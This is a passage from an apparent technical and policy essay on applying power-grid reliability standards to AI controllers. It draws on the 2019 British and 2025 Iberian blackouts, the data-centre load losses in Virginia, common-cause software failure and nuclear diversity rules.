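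Each time a scheme operates, or fails to operate when expected, its owner has 120 days to analyse what happened. The analysis must establish whether the right conditions triggered the scheme, whether it responded as designed, whether it solved the problem, and whether it had unintended effects. The question about unintended effects would have been the important one for the S Line scheme, which responded as designed.

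That pace suits schemes that act rarely. An AI that adjusts its batteries every five minutes would take 34,560 actions before the first analysis was due. Software would have to check each action against the predicted effect, and people would examine the mismatches and any command that a limit blocked. The owner would also need to write down beforehand when the AI should act. Otherwise nobody could tell whether it had failed to operate "when expected" or had responded "as designed".

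If any of these checks reveals a fault, the owner has up to six months to submit a plan for correcting it. The standard sets no general deadline for finishing the work, though operators may restrict how the grid runs in the meantime. With an AI, it would be simpler to withdraw its authority until the fault is corrected, but this is possible only if the grid can run without the AI.

Coordinators must keep a database of schemes and update it at least once a year, so that other companies can see which schemes might affect them. The database must describe the conditions that trigger each scheme but does not need to list detailed settings, although operators in 2011 needed the exact figure of 8,000 amperes. For an AI, the entry should include the limits on its authority and the version now running, and the control room's screens should show both.

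### Retraining and re-approval

Retraining is the usual way to correct a learned controller, and the retrained controller may need approval again. Under PRC-012-2, an owner must go back to the coordinator before putting a "functionally modified" scheme into service. Functional modifications include changes to the conditions a scheme monitors, the actions it takes, its level of redundancy, and its logic "beyond correcting existing errors". Replacing hardware also counts unless the new part does the same job as the old one.

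An owner may change a scheme's threshold without a new review if nothing else changes. In NERC's example, the owner of a scheme that sheds load when a line reaches 1,000 amperes may raise the threshold to 1,100. An AI developer could argue that retraining is the same sort of change, because it alters only the network's numerical weights and not its structure, inputs or possible outputs. The developer could also call the retraining a correction of an existing error.

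Both arguments are weak. An engineer who raises a threshold from 1,000 to 1,100 amperes knows which cases will turn out differently, but new weights can change a network's response to any input, including inputs unrelated to the reason for retraining. An engineer can also correct one faulty line of relay logic and see that the others are unchanged, whereas retraining a network to fix one mistake may introduce another. Retraining should therefore count as a change of logic, even when it is meant to correct an error.

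If every retraining took the full four months to review, an owner could update the controller only three times a year. Some owners would delay useful corrections to avoid the wait, and others would look for ways to classify their changes as something other than retraining.

The two component tests may offer a way to shorten the wait. If the test of wrong operation covers every command the AI can send, its result depends only on the equipment and the outside limits, so retraining doesn't change it. The coordinator could therefore approve the limits once and revisit them only when the limits, the equipment or the grid changes. The result of the test of failure to act may depend on what the network does. If a simple relay can do the job without the AI, that result also survives retraining, and the owner could put a retrained network into service after running the case library. But if the grid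 relies on the network to respond correctly, each new version needs a full review.

This would give owners a strong reason to build the backup. They would still have to check interactions, since a retrained controller may respond differently to nearby controllers even if it stays within its limits. The coordinator could keep the submitted copies of those controllers and rerun the joint simulation with each new version.

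The owner must also know when the controller has changed. NERC asks owners to explain how they upgrade the internal software of any device that a scheme shares with other functions. Tracking changes is harder with a language model hosted by an outside company, because the company may replace the model without the grid operator doing anything. In August 2026, NERC was taking comments on a project about the risks of third-party cloud services. An owner could require the supplier to keep one fixed version available and have the control system refuse commands from any other version.

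A controller that keeps learning while in service has no fixed version to submit for approval. Its owner could freeze the weights and submit each new set. Otherwise the coordinator could approve only the limits on what the controller can do, and operators would have to run the grid as if it might take any action within those limits or fail to act.

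## Failures that were not on the list in Britain in 2019 and Iberia in 2025

The grids that collapsed in 2003, 2006 and 2011 had all stopped meeting N-1 beforehand, and their operators could have discovered this with a better check. Britain in 2019 and Spain and Portugal in 2025 are harder cases for the rule. By the operators' accounts, both grids had passed the required checks. Each then had a combination of failures that nobody had listed.

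### Britain: one lightning strike, three losses

At about 16:52 on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. According to National Grid ESO (2020), then Britain's system operator, relays cleared the fault in under a tenth of a second, and the line returned to normal operation about 20 seconds later.

The strike also disconnected about 500 megawatts (MW) of small generators on local networks. Their "loss of mains" protection switches a generator off when it appears to have lost its connection to the main grid, and a lightning strike can have similar electrical effects. National Grid ESO regarded this loss as normal. But within seconds two large plants also cut their output, the Hornsea offshore wind farm by 737 MW and the Little Barford gas power station by 641 MW, according to *National Grid Power Outage Report Published*, a summary by the consultancy TNEI.

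The total loss was therefore about 1,878 MW. National Grid ESO sized its automatic backup to cover the loss of the single biggest generator, which at that time meant holding 1,000 MW. It used all of this backup, but the frequency still fell below the normal range. Load shedding then cut off about 5% of demand, according to ITV News' *Blackout report blames ‘extremely rare and unexpected’ lightning strike* (2019). About 1.1 million customers lost power.

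The two large plants should have stayed connected, and their owners each agreed to pay £4.5 million into a fund run by the energy regulator, according to Ofgem's *Investigation into 9 August 2019 power outage*. But losing either plant together with the small generators would still have exceeded the backup, with a combined loss of 1,237 MW for Hornsea or 1,141 MW for Little Barford. The reserve covered the loss of a large generator, but not the additional loss of the small ones that the same lightning was expected to disconnect. Customers would not necessarily have lost power in either case, because load shedding starts only after a deep fall in frequency.

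Current News reports that the operator judged the two large trips "entirely independent of each other", meaning that neither plant's failure caused the other's. N-1 also assumes that the failures don't share a trigger. If two plants each trip five times a year for unrelated reasons, they will trip within a minute of each other about once in 10,000 years. But if 100 lightning strikes a year disturb both plants, and each plant has a separate 1 in 50 chance of tripping at each strike, they will trip together about once in 25 years, even though neither affects the other.

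A list with separate entries for "this line trips" and "this generator trips" misses such cases. An entry for "lightning strikes this line" would include everything the strike is likely to disconnect.

A controller also caused the failure at Hornsea. The wind farm's control system became unstable when the lightning disturbed the voltage, and the owner later updated the software.

### Iberia: remedies that raised the voltage

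At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power completely. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, appointed a panel of 49 experts, who published their final report in March 2026. The panel's press briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage.

A heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power, while a lightly loaded high-voltage line produces it, which raises the voltage. Operators can lower the voltage by having generators absorb reactive power or by connecting large coils called shunt reactors, which also absorb it. If the voltage rises too far, relays disconnect generators to protect them.

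In the half hour before the collapse, power and voltage on the grid swung back and forth in two separate oscillations. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* dates the first to between 12:03 and 12:08, at 0.63 cycles a second, and the second to between 12:19 and 12:22, at 0.2 cycles a second. The panel traced the first to converters in one part of southern Spain. Converters are the electronics that connect solar plants and batteries to the grid. The Spanish operator's report, Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), points to a single solar plant in Badajoz province and considers a fault in its internal controls likely. The second oscillation was a known type, in which regions of Europe's grid swing against one another.

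Red Eléctrica responded with measures it had agreed in advance with the French operator. It reconnected lines, cut exports, and switched a direct-current link to France to a mode that sends a constant amount of power. The oscillations died away, but the extra lines and smaller exports left the network more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. The oscillations had temporarily lowered the voltage, so operators had disconnected some shunt reactors. They began reconnecting the reactors at 12:22, but by 12:32 only about 58% of the country's reactor capacity was in service. Red Eléctrica had also asked for another gas-fired plant to help control the voltage, but the plant needed an hour and a half to start.

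Each step addressed the operators' immediate problem. An action gate that checked only line loading would have approved the cut in exports, since lower flows make overloads less likely. To detect the side effect on voltage, a gate would have to calculate how much further the voltage could safely rise and record each step in a ledger like the one for the three-bus grid.

### Ninety seconds

At 12:32 the voltage began to climb quickly. Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW in 48 seconds, partly to follow their schedules. These plants ran at a fixed power factor, so the reactive power they absorbed fell in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that, at a typical power factor, the 500 MW cut reduced absorption by about 100 megavars (Mvar, the unit of reactive power).

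| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants start to reduce output; the voltage rises |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, losing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in five provinces start to disconnect, losing another 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
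| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects and the grid collapses |

The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 Mvar, more absorption than the 500 MW reduction had removed. Losing them raised the voltage at the nearby substation from about 418 to 424 kilovolts. Each disconnection removed more absorption and pushed other plants towards their limits. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* reports that the panel's coordinator put the point of no return at 12:33:18. That was 21 seconds after the Granada trip, too soon for anyone in the control room to connect more reactors by hand.

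The blackout cut off all demand, which Digital Substation, a trade publication, puts at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. Restoring supply took up to 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

The automatic defences worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. As generators disconnected, the frequency fell and load shedding began to disconnect customers. This is the right response to a shortage of generation, but it also lightens the load on the lines, which raises the voltage further. A relay that disconnects customers would be a sensible fallback for the AI on the three-bus grid, but it could do harm in an overvoltage emergency. A fallback needs testing against different kinds of emergency, including ones where its usual action makes things worse.

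The direct-current link caused a similar difficulty. The operators had switched it to constant-power mode to stop an oscillation, so it was still exporting 1,000 MW to France half an hour later, when Spain was running short of power. To test a change of mode properly, a gate has to simulate how the equipment will behave in the new mode after later failures.

### What the security checks had covered

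According to Red Eléctrica (2026), the panel's final report says that all the analyses carried out showed the system meeting every security criterion in the regulations. Digital Substation gives a narrower account, in which the operators' coordination calculations showed the system was N-1 secure through that morning. Both accounts describe only the results of calculations, so they don't establish whether the calculations modelled the danger.

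They probably did not. Albustami and Taha point out that the usual contingency software checks voltages on the transmission network. The relays that disconnected the plants often measured voltage elsewhere, either on the far side of a transformer or inside the plant's own network. At Granada, the transmission voltage just before the trip was about 418 kilovolts, within even the stricter European limit of 420, but the voltage on the other side of the transformer was high enough to trip the relay.

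Red Eléctrica argues that the Iberian blackout went far beyond what N-1 covers. The company counts the wrongful disconnections as at least N-9. Its earlier count, in its 2025 report, was as high as N-12 and included the two oscillations and the failure of conventional power stations to absorb enough reactive power.

The number of separate failures is debatable. Red Eléctrica says each disconnection raised the voltage slightly and so caused others. If so, the later trips were consequences of the earlier ones, and a contingency analysis is supposed to include a failure's consequences. A simulation that included the plants' relays might have shown at 12:32 that the grid could not withstand the loss of a single element, the Granada transformer. It is hard to be sure, because the voltage was already rising for other reasons and the records are incomplete. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid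 Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying it could not identify why some generators tripped, because their owners had no fault recordings.

Red Eléctrica's better argument is that the plants did not follow the rules. The panel found that many relay settings differed from the requirements, and that some conventional power stations provided less voltage support than they should have. Red Eléctrica reports that when panel members from outside the company simulated those stations absorbing more reactive power, the blackout did not happen. An operator cannot easily simulate a plant that behaves differently from its declared settings.

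But operators had some warning that plants might disconnect early. Just after 11:00 that morning, as the voltage recovered from a dip, two railway transformers in Zaragoza province tripped although the transmission voltage was within limits. Red Eléctrica described this as a possible prelude to what happened later. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) found that overvoltage had frequently disconnected generators and customers in Spain before. Iberdrola and Endesa, two utilities with power stations in Spain, paid EPRI, a research institute, for the review. Both utilities have an interest in the findings, as does Red Eléctrica. The Energy Institute reported that Aelec, the Spanish utilities' association, blamed Red Eléctrica for not having enough voltage control available.

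EPRI also counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage control during the morning. It noted that control rooms typically run their analysis tools every five or ten minutes, or when someone triggers them, so operators can make several changes before new results are available. An AI that switched equipment every few seconds would have the same problem unless the gate made it wait for those results.

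The overvoltage in Spain was too short to count as a violation on the official scale for classifying incidents. The voltage stayed above 110% of normal for 16 seconds, according to the chapter of the final report that gruizlegal (2026) reproduces in *Informe final sobre el apagón*, and the scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. The earlier oscillations did not meet any of the scale's criteria either. Training a controller to avoid violations on that scale would not have taught it to avoid this overvoltage.

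### What the panel recommended

The panel recommended that generators, including wind and solar plants, adjust their reactive power in response to voltage wherever possible, instead of running at a fixed power factor. It also recommended that operators switch shunt reactors automatically and have enough reactive power available from both slow and fast devices. It said Spain should keep its main network between 380 and 420 kilovolts. Spain had allowed up to 435, the level above which some generators no longer had to stay connected. The panel also wanted limits on how abruptly plants change their output.

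Under its monitoring recommendations, which are voluntary, operators would see the remaining reactive power margin in real time and get early warning of rapid voltage changes. More high-resolution instruments would help them detect and locate oscillations. Operators would also check generators' protection settings and investigate every unexpected trip during normal operation, to find wrong settings before they contribute to a larger failure.

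Most of the measures in Power Magazine's account of the report aim to stop one loss from causing the next, and none requires operators to plan for nine simultaneous losses. Albustami and Taha's simulations support that approach. The simulations reproduced the mechanism of the blackout on a 2,000-bus model grid, where a reduction in renewable output led to the collapse of an area. When the plants controlled voltage instead of running at a fixed power factor, none of them tripped.

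The same researchers tested a method of predicting which plants would trip next. They tried 185 events on four smaller model grids, and 55 of the events caused further trips. The method flagged all 55 and raised five false alarms. But it needs good information from inside the plants. With measurements from the transmission side alone, 98% of the plants lacked enough data for a conclusion, and the method could not certify any event as safe. Without measurements from inside the plants, an action gate on a grid like Spain's would have to refuse most proposals.

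### The case for a fixed list

One way for an operator to decide which failures to prepare for is to keep a fixed list and add to it after surprises like these.

Such a list is clear to everyone who has to use it. In Britain, an outsider could compare the size of the biggest generator with the amount of backup the operator held. NERC could identify FirstEnergy's violations in 2003 because its policy set a 30-minute limit. If the policy had asked only for a reasonable level of risk, FirstEnergy could have argued that 30 minutes was too strict for a mild summer afternoon.

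A fixed list also lets operators refuse a request without first having to win an argument about likelihood. They are often under pressure to approve requests, because security costs money every day and blackouts are rare. In 2006 E.ON's staff had a ship waiting, and they were confident from experience that the grid would survive the loss of another line.

The disadvantage of the list is that failures outside it may get little attention. Red Eléctrica could answer its critics by saying the event exceeded N-1, which moves the discussion from whether the grid was safe to whether the operator complied. Rules can also be slow to change. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes that the Spanish operator had already identified the lack of voltage control by renewable plants and was waiting for regulators to approve new requirements.

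Adding every unexpected failure to the list would be expensive. To cover the whole 2019 loss at all times, Britain would have needed nearly twice as much backup, even on calm days when lightning was very unlikely.

### The case for weighing probability and cost

Britain changed its security standard after the 2019 event. Since 2021, the grid operator has published a Frequency Risk and Control Report, which Ofgem has to approve. The operator considers events that could push the frequency out of range, including the loss of a large generator together with the small generators that the same fault disconnects. It estimates how often each event would happen and how far the frequency would move. Then it compares the cost of extra protection with the risk it would remove, and proposes which events to secure against.

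Suppose, using invented figures, that an extra 500 MW of reserve costs £5 per megawatt per hour, or about £22 million a year. Suppose also that holding it all year would prevent one disconnection every 25 years, in which customers would lose 1,000 MW for an hour, and that each megawatt-hour lost would cost them £20,000. The disconnection would cost £20 million, or £800,000 a year on average, so the reserve isn't worth holding all year. But if nearly all of the risk falls in 200 stormy hours a year, holding the reserve only during those hours costs £500,000 and is worthwhile. A fixed rule that ignored the weather would either waste about £21 million a year or leave the risk uncovered.

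This method can also justify less protection. Later editions of the British report supported running the grid with less inertia, the spinning mass that slows changes in frequency, because the savings were large compared with the added risk. That decision may well be right, and a fixed rule might have kept an unnecessary cost in place for years.

The weakness is that the answer depends on numbers that are hard to know. If the disconnection in the example would happen once in 100 years instead of once in 25, preventing it is worth only £200,000 a year, and even the stormy-hours reserve is too expensive. One such event in a decade is compatible with either frequency, so somebody who wants to spend less can choose the lower one and would be difficult to prove wrong.

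Extreme events make this worse. Iberia lost about 31,500 MW of demand. If customers were without power for eight hours on average, they lost about 250,000 megawatt-hours, which would cost £5 billion at the value used above. A one in 500 chance of such a blackout each year adds £10 million to the annual risk, far more than the smaller disconnections do. The result would then depend mostly on that probability, for which there is almost no data. Before April 2025, an analyst might have left out the Iberian sequence because no blackout in continental Europe had happened that way.

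The common European method for security analysis, which ACER approved in 2019, is one way to combine the approaches. It keeps the loss of single elements on the list at all times and adds certain multiple losses when something makes them more likely, such as severe weather or a known defect in a type of equipment. The operator only has to judge whether a specific warning sign is present, which is easier to audit than an estimate that a failure will happen once in 25 or once in 100 years.

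### Listing the failures of an AI controller

A fixed list of failures for an AI controller would describe them by their effect on the grid, as the tests of wrong operation and failure to act do. The equipment could stop responding, hold its last setting, or move to the worst setting the AI is allowed to choose.

The events of 2019 and 2025 suggest some additions to the list of failures. A permitted command can do as much harm as a fault if it is carried out fast enough. For example, if an AI managed 500 MW of solar plants at a fixed power factor and cut their output within a few seconds because the price had fallen, it would remove about 100 Mvar of absorption, as the Spanish plants did over 48 seconds. The list should therefore include the AI's largest allowed change at its fastest allowed speed, and engineers should simulate that change with the full AC equations and the relays of nearby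 plants.

Hornsea's failure is also a real example of the combination considered for the three-bus grid, in which a grid fault sets off a controller error. The list should name the fault that triggers the error, as in "lightning strikes this line and the AI sends its worst command".

A probabilistic approach runs into the lack of failure history. If a controller runs for some number of years without a failure, and failures would occur at a constant rate, the highest rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level is:

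highest plausible failures per year = 3 / years without a failure

One clean year therefore cannot rule out a controller that fails three times a year on average. Showing that it fails less than once in 100 years would take 300 clean years. Running 300 copies for one year would not show the same thing, because the copies share their software and may all fail under the same rare condition, which might not occur that year. Simulation can supply many more hours, but only under conditions that somebody thought to simulate, and neither the Iberian cascade nor Hornsea's instability was on an operator's list.

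The operator can still use cost to work out how reliable the AI would have to be. Suppose that giving an AI control of 400 MW of batteries instead of 200 MW would save £2 million a year. The grid would survive the AI's worst command with 200 MW, but with 400 MW that command would disconnect customers at a cost of £20 million. Giving the AI control of 400 MW is therefore worthwhile only if it fails less than once in ten years, and showing that from experience alone would take 30 years without a failure. A new controller should therefore start with 200 MW. The fixed rule leads to the same decision without this calculation, but the owner can also use the calculation to see how much evidence would justify a change.

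Probabilities are still useful for the equipment and weather around the AI, because operators have long records of how often lines trip and storms arrive. Operators could assume that the AI will eventually send its worst command, and use those records to decide which equipment failures to combine with it on a given day. During a storm, the gate could reduce the AI's authority, much as the European method adds double losses to the list.

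The panel's advice to investigate every unexpected trip would help build a record faster. Harmful AI failures should be rare, but the outside limits may block an unsafe command every few weeks, and each blocked command is evidence of how the controller goes wrong. If the blocked commands cluster around voltage dips, for example, the operator has found a trigger to add to the list. The record applies only to the version of the controller that produced it, so retraining the controller restarts the count of clean years.

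## One defect in every copy of a controller

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a fault on one power line in northern Virginia caused data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts (MW) to disconnect from the grid. Many of their protective controls followed the same rule and responded to the same event, although their owners had not planned to act together. N-1 assumes that failures are independent. Controllers that share their logic can violate that assumption even when every copy is working as intended.

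### Sixty load points and one rule

The trouble began when a lightning arrester, which shields a line from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line. According to NERC's *Incident Review*, relays switched the line off, and automatic equipment then tried to reconnect it in case the fault had cleared. The fault was permanent, so each attempt to reconnect the line caused another fault, for a total of six in 82 seconds. Relays ended every fault in less than a tenth of a second, as they should, but each time the voltage nearby dropped to 25–40% of normal.

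Data centres have batteries or flywheels to carry them through such dips, and those with batteries usually go back to grid power as soon as the voltage recovers. But the owners told NERC about another scheme, which typically moves the building to backup power after three dips within a minute, until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW dropped off the grid at that moment and did not return for hours.

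In *Data Center Event*, Bauer (2025) counts about 60 load points at 25 to 30 substations, none of which lost more than 85 MW. The worst case on a contingency list that removed one load point at a time would have been 85 MW, but the actual loss was almost 18 times as large. The grid withstood it. Frequency rose only to 60.047 cycles a second, and voltage rose as much as 7% above normal until operators disconnected some capacitor banks.

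No data centre's equipment had malfunctioned. The counting rule makes sense for a single building, since repeated dips may mean that worse is coming and switching to backup power has little downside. Shalin Savalia, an Amazon Web Services engineer giving a personal view in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, argues that the campuses tripped together because the industry copied its reference designs from one campus to the next. The equipment did vary, and NERC describes several kinds of backup supply from different vendors. But owners can add the counting rule to either common battery layout, so varied hardware gave little protection against a shared rule.

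The result also depended on timing. If the second round of reconnection attempts had come a minute later, with the remaining attempts at the same intervals, no one-minute period would have contained three dips, although the margin would have been less than half a second. Savalia describes the event as a failure to coordinate two protection schemes, one on the line and one in the buildings. A study of either scheme alone would have found nothing wrong.

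### The regulators' response

NERC had seen such losses since 2022, and its *Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) records that planning studies had not predicted them. In May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, the highest of its three alert levels (Lauby, *NERC Large Load Actions*, 2026). It was the third Level 3 alert NERC had ever issued.

NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), the text of the alert, advises planners to identify credible contingencies in which many computational loads (data centres and cryptocurrency mines) drop off the grid together, and to add them to their contingency files. Britain lacked this kind of entry in 2019. Planners should also collect the settings that determine when a data centre leaves the grid and when it returns. A change in those settings, or a switch from cryptocurrency mining to AI training, should prompt a new review. Companies had to report what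 they were doing about the alert, but NERC could not penalise them for ignoring its advice.

On 16 July 2026, FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) gave NERC until 31 December to file the first mandatory standards for computational loads, and until 1 March 2027 to submit a plan for further ones.

Six days after the order, northern Virginia had a larger event. PJM reports that a 230-kilovolt line failed and that 2,970 MW of data centres moved to backup power. The resulting rise in voltage caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. Demand across PJM fell by about 3,800 MW. PJM brought generation back into balance with demand within nine minutes and reported no significant effect on reliability.

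The second group of data centres disconnected because the first had, much as each disconnection in Spain led to others. A study of a common-cause failure therefore has to include these later losses.

NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) summarises the August drafts, which would require owners to install fault recorders and supply data on how their sites trip and recover. PJM points out that this first phase will not specify how deep or how long a voltage dip a data centre must ride through (stay connected during), and expects such requirements in 2027. Meier also describes a planned proposal to make planners and operators study the clustered loss of these loads, though it was uncertain when work on it could start. For now, including the joint loss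 on the contingency list is advised but not required.

The standards would cover sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). The average loss at each load point in 2024 was about 25 MW, but one site can have several connections, so the threshold would cover more sites than that average suggests. A size threshold is still poorly suited to protecting against common causes, because a hundred small sites with the same rule can do as much harm as a few large ones.

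### Why a second copy adds so little

Engineers normally protect against a broken controller by installing a second one. Suppose a controller fails once in every 1,000 times it has to act. If two such controllers fail independently, both fail together once in every million times. If the same defect causes every failure in both, they always fail together, and the pair is no more reliable than one controller.

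Most real pairs fall in between. Let p be the chance that one controller fails on a given demand, and b the share of its failures that come from a cause common to both. Then, approximately:

chance that both fail = b × p + ((1 − b) × p)²

The first term is the probability that a shared cause makes both controllers fail at once. The second is the probability that two separate failures coincide. With p at 1 in 1,000, the results are as follows.

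| Share of failures with a common cause | Two controllers both fail | Three controllers all fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Even if only one failure in a hundred has a common cause, the pair fails 11 times as often as it would if all failures were independent. A third copy then makes almost no difference, because the shared cause disables it too. The money for a third copy would be better spent on reducing b.

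Two controllers can also fail together without sharing a defect, even if their programs have nothing in common. Suppose one demand in 100 is unusually hard, and each controller, unaffected by the other, fails on one in ten of the hard demands and on none of the others. Each then fails once in 1,000 demands overall, and both fail together on one in 100 of the hard demands, which is once in 10,000 overall. An operator who measured only the average failure rates and assumed the failures were independent would expect both to fail together once in 1,000,000 demands, a hundredth of the actual rate.

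### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

A natural response is to have separate teams write their own versions of the software. Computer scientists call this N-version programming (the N is unrelated to N-1). The versions run on the same inputs, and the system uses the majority answer. The method gets its full benefit only if the versions fail independently, and two computer scientists tested that in the 1980s.

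For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to each write a program from the same specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could consult any reference book but not discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 finished programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted version that had been through several million tests.

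Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases, including six that never failed. The other four were right in more than 99%. Yet on some inputs, eight programs failed together. If failures were independent, the chance of this happening even once in the million tests would have been less than one in ten billion, even at the highest failure rates these figures allow. Overall, Knight and Leveson found far more joint failures than independence predicts.

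The students had not copied from one another, but people who work alone still tend to make mistakes in the same places. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar, which fits the example of the hard demands.

The experiment covered only one problem, most of the programmers had only a few months' experience, and its random inputs may not resemble those a real system receives. It also doesn't show that a second version is useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Hatton, who argued that several versions can still be more reliable than one without being independent. In the calculation above, a pair with a 10% shared cause still fails about ten times less often than a single controller, but it would be wrong to claim the further hundredfold reduction that independence would give.

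Two programs can also be useful without a vote. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, where two programs controlled the slats and flaps and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. On part of the Swedish railways, signals turned red if two programs disagreed. Both arrangements need a safe state to fall back on. A grid often has one, such as leaving every generator at its present output, but after a line has tripped, doing nothing may be dangerous. Comparison also misses any case where both programs give the same wrong answer. Two wrong controllers always agree if the choice is whether to trip a line, but if they are choosing an output in megawatts, their wrong answers may differ enough for the comparison to reveal them.

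### Measuring the overlap between AI models

The same question arises for AI-written software and for AI that controls equipment directly. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* notes that programmers who share a training background or reference materials tend to misread a specification in the same way. Language models learn from much of the same public text, so they may share more mistakes than Knight and Leveson's students did. They may also make mistakes that no person would, so a model and a person could be a better pair than two models or two people.

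*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tests programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems, in five programming languages and with three ways of prompting. The researchers can therefore separate the effect of changing the model from the effects of changing the language or the prompt. This distinction matters to an owner who wants two different controllers, because changing a prompt is much cheaper than buying a second model.

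A grid operator would need to repeat this kind of measurement on its own controllers, because two models that fail on different programming problems may still misread the same voltage dip. Suppose an operator tests two controllers on a library of 10,000 recorded and simulated disturbances, and one fails on 50 of them and the other on 40. If the failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures would be 50 × 40 / 10,000, or 0.2. If the controllers share 20 failures instead, the second has a 40% chance of failing when the first one does. The operator should use that 40% when deciding how far to rely on the second controller as a backup.

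Finding no joint failures would be encouraging, but it would not show that they are as rare as one in a million. By the rule used earlier for clean years, 10,000 cases without a joint failure rule out only rates above 3 in 10,000. To support the lower figure, the operator would need three million such cases. Only simulation could supply that many, and it would test only the conditions its designers thought to include.

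The cases should also lean towards difficult conditions, where joint failures are likely. If the library covered mostly quiet periods, both controllers would get excellent scores, but those scores would provide almost no information about how much their failures overlap.

### The nuclear industry's version of the problem

Nuclear regulators faced this problem when plants began to replace wired safety controls with software. Under the single-failure criterion, a reactor's safety systems must work even if any one of their components fails. Like the test of the controller, this rule applies to the protective equipment itself. Designers meet it with redundancy. For example, four channels might each measure the pressure in a reactor, and the reactor shuts down if any two signal a problem. The system can then still shut down the reactor when one channel is dead, and it won't do so because of a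 single false alarm.

If all four channels run the same program, and the program mishandles some pattern of readings, the reactor may not shut down when it should. No component has broken. The defect has been in the software since the engineers installed it, and the event that exposes it reaches every channel at the same time. An analysis that removes one component at a time will not find it. NEI's *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2021), a draft by the industry's trade association, makes the related point that digital systems connect functions that used to be separate, and these connections can defeat the redundancy in a design.

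In 1993, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) added a separate assessment of diversity and defence in depth instead of extending the single-failure criterion to cover software. Diversity means having different ways to do the same job, and defence in depth means having several layers of protection. As NEI describes the assessment, the applicant goes through the events in the plant's safety analysis and, for each one, assumes that a common failure has occurred in the digital system. If that failure could disable a safety function, the plant must have a different means of performing either that function or another one that protects the plant. The applicant must also document why the same failure is unlikely to affect the backup.

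Two concessions in the policy keep this affordable. The applicant may use best-estimate calculations, which predict the realistic outcome instead of the most pessimistic one. The backup also does not have to meet the standards for safety equipment, provided its quality is good enough for the conditions it would have to work in.

The same procedure would suit AI controllers on a grid. For each entry on the contingency list, the operator would test what happens if every copy of the AI fails to act at once, and if every copy operates wrongly at once. On the three-bus grid, the simple relay would count as the diverse backup, even though it cuts off some customers.

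The eighth revision of the NRC staff's review guidance, in force when NEI was writing, gave applicants three ways to avoid assuming a common failure. They could build diversity into the system itself, test it extensively, or use another method that the NRC had approved. Testing can work for a very simple device. One with ten on/off inputs and no memory has only 1,024 input combinations, so engineers can try them all. A neural network that reads 30 measurements, each with 100 possible values, has 10⁶⁰ input combinations, so testing can cover only a tiny sample.

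NEI preferred the third way because a second, different system is expensive. It proposed that the applicant first calculate how much the risk of reactor damage would rise if the digital system failed completely. The larger the increase, the stronger the safeguards against shared defects would have to be, and above a certain threshold the applicant would have to change the design. The applicant would then use a structured hazard analysis to look for harmful commands as well as missing ones, and would score each safeguard.

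The proposal's first step suits AI because it measures the consequences of total failure, regardless of how likely that failure is. The scores are less convincing because they rate how well a safeguard would prevent or catch defects that nobody has found yet, and applicants have an interest in rating their own safeguards highly. NEI acknowledged that its method did not fully conform to the 1993 policy and recommended changing the policy. The NRC has since moved in that direction. It adopted a broader policy that allows risk-based arguments in 2023 and issued a ninth revision of the guidance in 2024.

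### Agents built on the same model

Suppose sixty companies each buy an AI agent to run their batteries. The agents have different names, instructions and suppliers, but all the suppliers use the same language model, so one defect in the model could affect all sixty agents. A grid operator who treats them as sixty independent controllers is making the same mistake as a planner who treated the sixty data centres in Virginia as independent.

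Running an agent several times and taking a majority vote reduces random errors. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can answer the same question differently. If it errs at random 5% of the time on a yes-or-no decision, the majority of three runs is wrong only about 0.7% of the time. But if the agent misreads an ambiguous instruction 80% of the time, the majority is wrong even more often, about 90% of the time. Voting would therefore be of little use against the shared defects that matter most to a grid.

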